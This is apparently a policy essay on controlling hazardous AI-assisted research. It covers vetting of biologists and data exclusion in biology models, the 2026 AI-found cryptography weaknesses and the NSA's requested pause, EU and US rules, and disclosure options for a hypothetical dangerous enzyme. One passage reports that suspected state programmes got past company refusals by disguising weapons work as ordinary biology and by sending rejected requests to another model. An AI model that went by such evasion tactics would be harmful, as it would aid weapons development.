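Leaving out data has advantages over vetting. It works against a dishonest insider whom no form would catch, and it gives a laboratory in a poor country the same model as Harvard. But a model that has learned nothing about a family of viruses is a poor tool for designing vaccines against them. Developers also have to leave out the right data. Forkast reported that scientists have used Evo models to design working viral genomes. The viruses in the 2025 work infect only bacteria, and Arc had deliberately kept data on such viruses in training, so this was not a failure of the exclusion. It does show how much a model can do with the data that remains.

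Leaving data out of training is least secure when the weights are public, because somebody with the missing data and enough skill could train the model further. Vetting is even less effective with open weights, because a developer that has published its weights cannot check, log or suspend users. A company's restrictions on a capability are effective only until an open-weight model has the same capability. Until then, they may provide useful time, for example for laboratories to develop treatments, which is a more modest goal than keeping the capability away from attackers permanently.

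### Should a company decide?

The security argument for vetting is strong, within limits. Anthropic cites the 2026 threat assessment by US intelligence agencies, which consider it likely that several states run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. If a model gives such a programme help it could not get elsewhere, selling the model to anyone with a credit card is hard to defend. Vetting delays some biologists, but they can recover from the delay.

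But a state programme is also the applicant best able to pass a check, because it can supply a real institute, real scientists and a plausible project. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports cases from September 2026 that involved researchers working on subjects such as bird flu and toxins. Anthropic believes that sophisticated attackers keep "plausible deniability" by making their work look like ordinary biology. In at least one case the researchers were also sending rejected requests to another AI model, so a refusal by one company may have achieved little. Vetting probably works best against lone amateurs and small groups, who gain the most from a model and have no institute to vouch for them.

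One of the requests Anthropic counted was for help with a grant proposal for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher had bad intentions. Under the American rules, a university committee and a funder would judge such a proposal after it was written. Here the company judged it first and refused to help, without a published standard or any duty to explain its decision. The researcher could still write the proposal unaided, but the difference between refusing help and forbidding research will matter less as scientists come to depend on these models.

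Developers also have their own interests in biology. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations, among them the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and Anthropic's own search for medicines, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. An academic group in the same field must describe its project to a possible competitor to get the best tool. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic or OpenAI has misused an application or favoured a partner, but the dispute over the ART enzyme shows how quickly such suspicions can arise.

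The best argument for letting companies vet scientists is that nobody else is ready to do it. The developer understands the model and can change a filter in days, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for it to manage the risk anyway. An independent body could take over deciding whether an institution is genuine and well run, which requires no knowledge of the model. Every developer could then accept the same approval, and scientists would not have to send project details to a competitor. The American government's part in Anthropic's programme is a step in that direction, but it creates a problem for scientists elsewhere. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable in June 2026, and Anthropic restored it first to a set of American organisations, with the government's approval. A European laboratory that builds a five-year project on such a model depends on decisions in Washington that it cannot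 influence.

Small and poor institutions are at a disadvantage even if everyone acts in good faith. A large drug company already has background checks, an insider-threat team and lawyers who can assess an indemnity. A four-person laboratory at a regional university may handle its samples just as safely but have none of these. Price is a smaller obstacle. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 free or cheap subscriptions, but a free subscription does not lift the biology filter. Anthropic is more flexible in its cybersecurity programme, which accepts independent researchers as individuals and aims to answer within seven business days. Biology may justify more caution, since an epidemic can't be patched the way a software flaw can, but a small laboratory could reasonably expect a deadline and reasons for a refusal. National funders could also let small institutions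 share one named lead and one set of access controls.

Checking users also does not guard against dangerous findings by honest people. Every participant in the search that found ART would have passed such a check. OpenAI's 24-hour duty covers misuse and breaches of the terms, so it does not apply when a scientist's permitted work turns up an unexpected hazard. The American policy of July 2026 has the same 24-hour limit but counts from when the result looks dangerous, which is the better trigger for open-ended research. OpenAI could add this trigger in a sentence. At present, the nearest equivalent is the customer's duty to report material changes to its application, which might apply if the finding changed the project's direction.

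### The group applies

The microbiology group now hopes to go beyond ranking enzymes and redesign the best harmless candidates so that they survive longer in the body. That is molecular design, so the commercial model it used first keeps sending the group's questions to a weaker model.

The group leader probably cannot apply alone, because the person who signs must be able to bind the university. The research office therefore has to check whether the university has the staff controls on OpenAI's list, name a programme lead, and decide whether the university can accept the indemnity. This could easily take longer than OpenAI's review. For Anthropic's programme, the office should first ask whether European universities are now eligible.

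The project description needs the most care because it limits what the group may do. A narrow description would serve the group better than "protein research", though that might satisfy the form. It should name the family of enzymes, list the people who will have access, and include the conditions set by the university's reviewers, above all that nobody uses the model to look for variants of the worrying enzyme. The group should also mention the enzyme's review, without identifying the enzyme, even though the published terms do not expressly ask about past results. A company that learns of the review later may doubt the rest of the application. The partners in Denver and New York and the drug company should apply for themselves, because lending them the university's access would probably breach the terms.

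The university would still need its own records if the group were approved. Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days by default, but the group's reviewers may look at the project only once a year, so the group needs to save its own logs. If the group were refused, it would be left with the fine-tuned open-weight model. No company keeps records of that model's use or can withdraw access to it, so the university should keep a list of approved users and a log for it too, even though nobody requires this.

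## Handling a discovery that turns out to be hazardous

Vetting, filters and proposal reviews all take place before anyone has a result. They would not have stopped the most worrying discoveries of late 2026, because the people who made them were honest and following good practice when they tested new AI models on mathematics.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

The encryption that protects websites, payments and messages relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. The two most common kinds are RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into two primes, and elliptic-curve encryption. A large quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency, NIST, has published post-quantum replacements based on different mathematics.

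Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption methods now in use. The companies reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when, according to their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They have not named the algorithms, described their methods or said when they made the discoveries.

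*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration and the companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a reprint of a Reuters report, attributes the request to the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government networks. Anthropic has held back such work since October, Google's came almost to a standstill in November, and OpenAI has paused too. VandeHei was less sure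 that all three had complied.

The findings became public on 2 December, when the NSA and two other agencies announced that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. It also told them to remove several encryption methods, some of which are common on websites (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies backed the faster switch, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

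Britain confirmed the discovery a day later. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that it was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in use (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

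In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

The pause may lead to lasting restrictions. On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, a first look for the agency at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that experts doubted the plan would work. The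 companies employ people from many countries, and a clearance rule could shut foreign researchers out of work they had started.

### Does slowing the research help?

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the 2012 Turing Award, accepts that discoverers should disclose carefully when people need time to assess a threat and fix it, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement while reportedly observing the NSA's pause.

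Some figures support her point about containment. Wheatley reports that some experts think the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind the American ones. If a rival could repeat the discovery after 90 days, secrecy from 5 December would cover less than half the time until the end of June 2027, when the two companies expect to have moved their own systems. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. The 90 days also started when the companies made the discovery, possibly months before they announced it.

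A rival with an equally good model still has to look in the right place and use the computing power. The NSA's worry about theft is also reasonable, because nobody can steal a result that does not exist. A pause of some weeks while the companies secure their laboratories is therefore defensible. A pause lasting years would leave defenders ignorant of weaknesses that others are free to find, so Goldwasser has the better argument there.

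### Which AI Act tier would have caught this work?

The work would fall in the lowest use tier because it involved no regulated product or banned practice, and Annex III has no entry for mathematics or for breaking codes. The nearest entry covers safety components in digital infrastructure, but a model that looks for flaws in an encryption method is not a component of any network. The stated purpose, "testing a model's mathematical ability", was accurate but sounds harmless, and a more detailed description would not have changed the tier.

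The rules for general-purpose models handle this better. The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI will almost certainly count as systemic-risk models once released, and both companies signed the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to assess risks including cyberattacks. The companies said they ran the tests to learn what their models could do before releasing them, which is close to what the Code requires.

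The Code treats testing as a way to measure a danger, but here the testing created one, because researchers had to let the models find weaknesses in cryptography to learn whether they could. The Act gives little guidance on what researchers should do next. The duty to report serious incidents covers events that lead to harm such as death or disrupted infrastructure, but here the models worked well and nobody was hurt. A provider must report its risk assessment to the AI Office before release, which could be long after the discovery. The joint statement mentions telling only the US government. It is also unclear how far the duties apply to a model that its developer has not released.

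A model built and used solely for mathematics would be further outside the regulation's scope, because the research exemption covers such models "including their output".

### Prepublication review and the fundamental research rule

The NSA faced this problem when academic cryptography grew quickly in the 1970s. In 1978 the US government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, then withdrew it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group organized by the American Council on Education proposed voluntary prepublication review. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask them to change or withhold material, and they could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

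Some researchers did send in their papers during the 1980s, but the scheme worked only if everyone who saw a paper respected the outcome. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by its employee Ralph Merkle. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed, but a reviewer passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. A request from an important customer is hard to refuse, and AI companies that want the government's goodwill may feel similar pressure even when they describe their cooperation as voluntary.

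President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". Under the directive, the government should leave such results unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government should classify the work. It should not restrict unclassified research except where a statute provides for it.

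The rule usefully forces a decision, because an official who wants research kept secret must classify it, ideally before it begins. If no one does, the scientist may publish. US export regulations similarly exclude fundamental research that researchers intend to publish.

The directive does not fit the 2026 findings well. Private companies made them with their own money and do not intend to publish the methods, so they resemble the proprietary research that the directive expressly excludes. Classifying them would also be awkward, because the 2009 executive order on classification lets the government classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. This may explain the interest in security clearances. People who accept a clearance also accept duties of secrecy, which would give the government some of the control it lacks over private mathematics.

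EU export law has a narrower exception. Regulation (EU) 2021/821 requires a licence to export listed dual-use items, including the technology needed to develop or produce them, and emailing a file abroad counts as an export. The controls on technology do not apply to information in the public domain or to basic scientific research, which the regulation defines as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

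The EU exception therefore leaves out much applied research that the American directive protects. The EU's list includes systems for defeating encryption. A proof that some problem is easier than mathematicians believed would probably count as basic research, while a tested program that uses the proof to read encrypted messages would not. The boundary between the two is uncertain, and authorities may draw it strictly. In 2013, for example, a Dutch court held that the exception did not cover the disputed bird flu paper, although an appeal court later set the ruling aside on procedural grounds.

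### When the control falls on the model

The American rule and the EU exception protect scientists' results but not their access to a company's model. That access matters more as research comes to depend on such models.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the government's new powers over releases as licensing in practice, although no law requires a licence.

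An export rule can remove a product from the domestic market as well as the foreign one. American controls can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A company that sells online access worldwide cannot quickly sort its customers by nationality, so its safest response may be to switch the model off for everyone. That is probably part of what happened in June.

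Users lost the models for 19 days, whatever they were using them for. A group halfway through an analysis had to wait or continue with a weaker model, and could not rerun its earlier steps to check them. European users were also at a disadvantage because the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. A laboratory can limit the damage by saving its prompts, outputs and code, and by testing in advance how well a second model does the same job. Open weights are the strongest protection, since a government cannot withdraw a copy that the laboratory already holds.

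VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that the arrangement resembles a secret regulatory regime. He approves of how the government handled the encryption findings. However, scientists cannot plan around unpublished rules, and a company cannot easily explain to its customers why a model is late.

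### Publish, delay, tell or withhold

A discoverer with a hazardous result has four basic choices, and can combine them.

| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Anyone can check the result and protect themselves | Attackers learn it as early as defenders | The danger is remote, or people can respond quickly |
| Delay | Experts can check it and defenders can prepare | Somebody else may find it, or it may leak | A fix is on its way |
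| Tell affected parties | The people able to fix the problem can start | Every person told is a possible leak, and insiders gain an advantage | A few identifiable parties can act |
| Withhold | Attackers have nothing to copy | Nobody else can correct errors or build defences | No defence exists and the result is hard to find again |

In a separate case that autumn, Anthropic briefly delayed publishing a new quantum attack it had found on certain lattice problems, which underlie some of the post-quantum standards. It shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which the reviewers issued the same day, concluded that breaking the current standards with this attack would take vastly more computation than with the best earlier attacks. Organisations could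 therefore keep switching to those standards. Two weeks were enough because the experts could confirm that publication put nobody in immediate danger, and readers received the mathematics together with an independent assessment.

The companies could not do the same with the weaknesses in deployed cryptography, because an attacker might be able to use the details. They told the government and withheld the details from the public, which is reasonable when a replacement already exists and organisations need time to install it. The public warning was awkward because organisations need to know that something is wrong before they will spend money on switching faster, but a warning without details leads to guesswork.

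*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes what followed. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which the government had briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged that the secret might be an attack on widely used elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. A former NSA official said people were reading too much into the advisories. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value. Soghoian fears a rushed migration that will cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down.

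If Valsorda is right, the guidance revealed much of the secret to readers who could use it. Otherwise, some organisations may be replacing the wrong things first. The government could have reduced both problems by agreeing with a wider group of cryptographers on which methods to replace first before the announcement, and then publishing one list that covered every older method, affected or not.

Discoverers also need to choose carefully whom to tell. The NSA protects networks and spies on foreign ones, so it may have reasons both to want a weakness fixed and to want it left alone. Soghoian would prefer NIST to speak for the government and cryptographers to get briefings they can discuss. In this case the NSA pushed hard for the switch, which counts in its favour, but a discoverer should still try to tell at least one body whose only job is defence.

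Secrecy was useful in cryptography because people could install a replacement for the vulnerable system. Biology has no equivalent, since cells cannot be updated like software, and vaccines and treatments take years to develop. Delaying publication of a biological finding is worthwhile mainly if somebody uses the time, for example to develop a test that detects the agent. Otherwise, delay only postpones the danger, though even that may have some value. The case for withholding a finding is therefore stronger in biology than in cryptography, provided that the result is hard to rediscover.

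### The enzyme after its review

Suppose the reviewers conclude that the microbiology group's enzyme has more than a trivial chance of causing serious harm, and that the result adds to what is already public. The group then cannot justify publishing immediately, because the benefit to patients is not enough and no defence is ready.

The group should deal with the drug company first because the company may already have the enzyme's name on its list. The group has to stop the company from making the enzyme, but an email asking everyone to avoid candidate 14 would point to the dangerous entry, which was also the problem with the NSA's guidance. The university's biosafety officer should instead speak to one named counterpart at the company, who can check whether anybody has ordered or made the enzyme. The group can then withdraw the whole list and send a new version. Most of the company's staff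 need to know only that the old list contained classification errors that are under review, which is true.

The group should also inform a public body that deals with biosecurity, if its country has one, and ask whether health authorities need to prepare. The university should not be the only institution that knows, because it has a commercial partnership to protect and may lose the few people who understand the case.

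The group can still publish the paper with what readers need, which is the method, the harmless enzymes and the laboratory tests, and leave out the worrying entry, provided that the journal's editor knows. Stating that the authors withheld results after a safety review would be honest, but it would also reveal that there is something to find. If the omission does not affect the paper's conclusions, it is enough to say that the list is a selection.

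Leaving out the entry achieves little if the group posts the model that ranked it, so the group should decide about the paper and the weights together. If the reviewers' small trial and their biosecurity specialist suggest the fine-tuning makes the enzyme much easier to find, the group should keep the weights private and let trusted colleagues run checks on its own computers. If the original open-weight model finds the enzyme almost as easily, holding back the fine-tuned version does little to prevent misuse, and the group should tell the public body that too.

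Before sending anything to Denver or New York, the group should ask the university's export control office to check the enzyme and the data against the EU's dual-use list. Most enzymes that kill bacteria are not on it, but some toxins are. The group should not assume that the basic-research exception applies, because its search for antibacterial drugs had a practical aim. Whether an enzyme counts as a "product" under the AI Act does not matter here, since the export exception depends on the aim of the work.

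The group should write down when it will reconsider, perhaps every six months, and what would change its mind. A published treatment or a reliable detection method would be a reason to release more. Another team publishing the same enzyme would be too, since secrecy would then only keep the group from helping with the response. The member who first raised the concern should have a vote on each decision, but the drug company should not.
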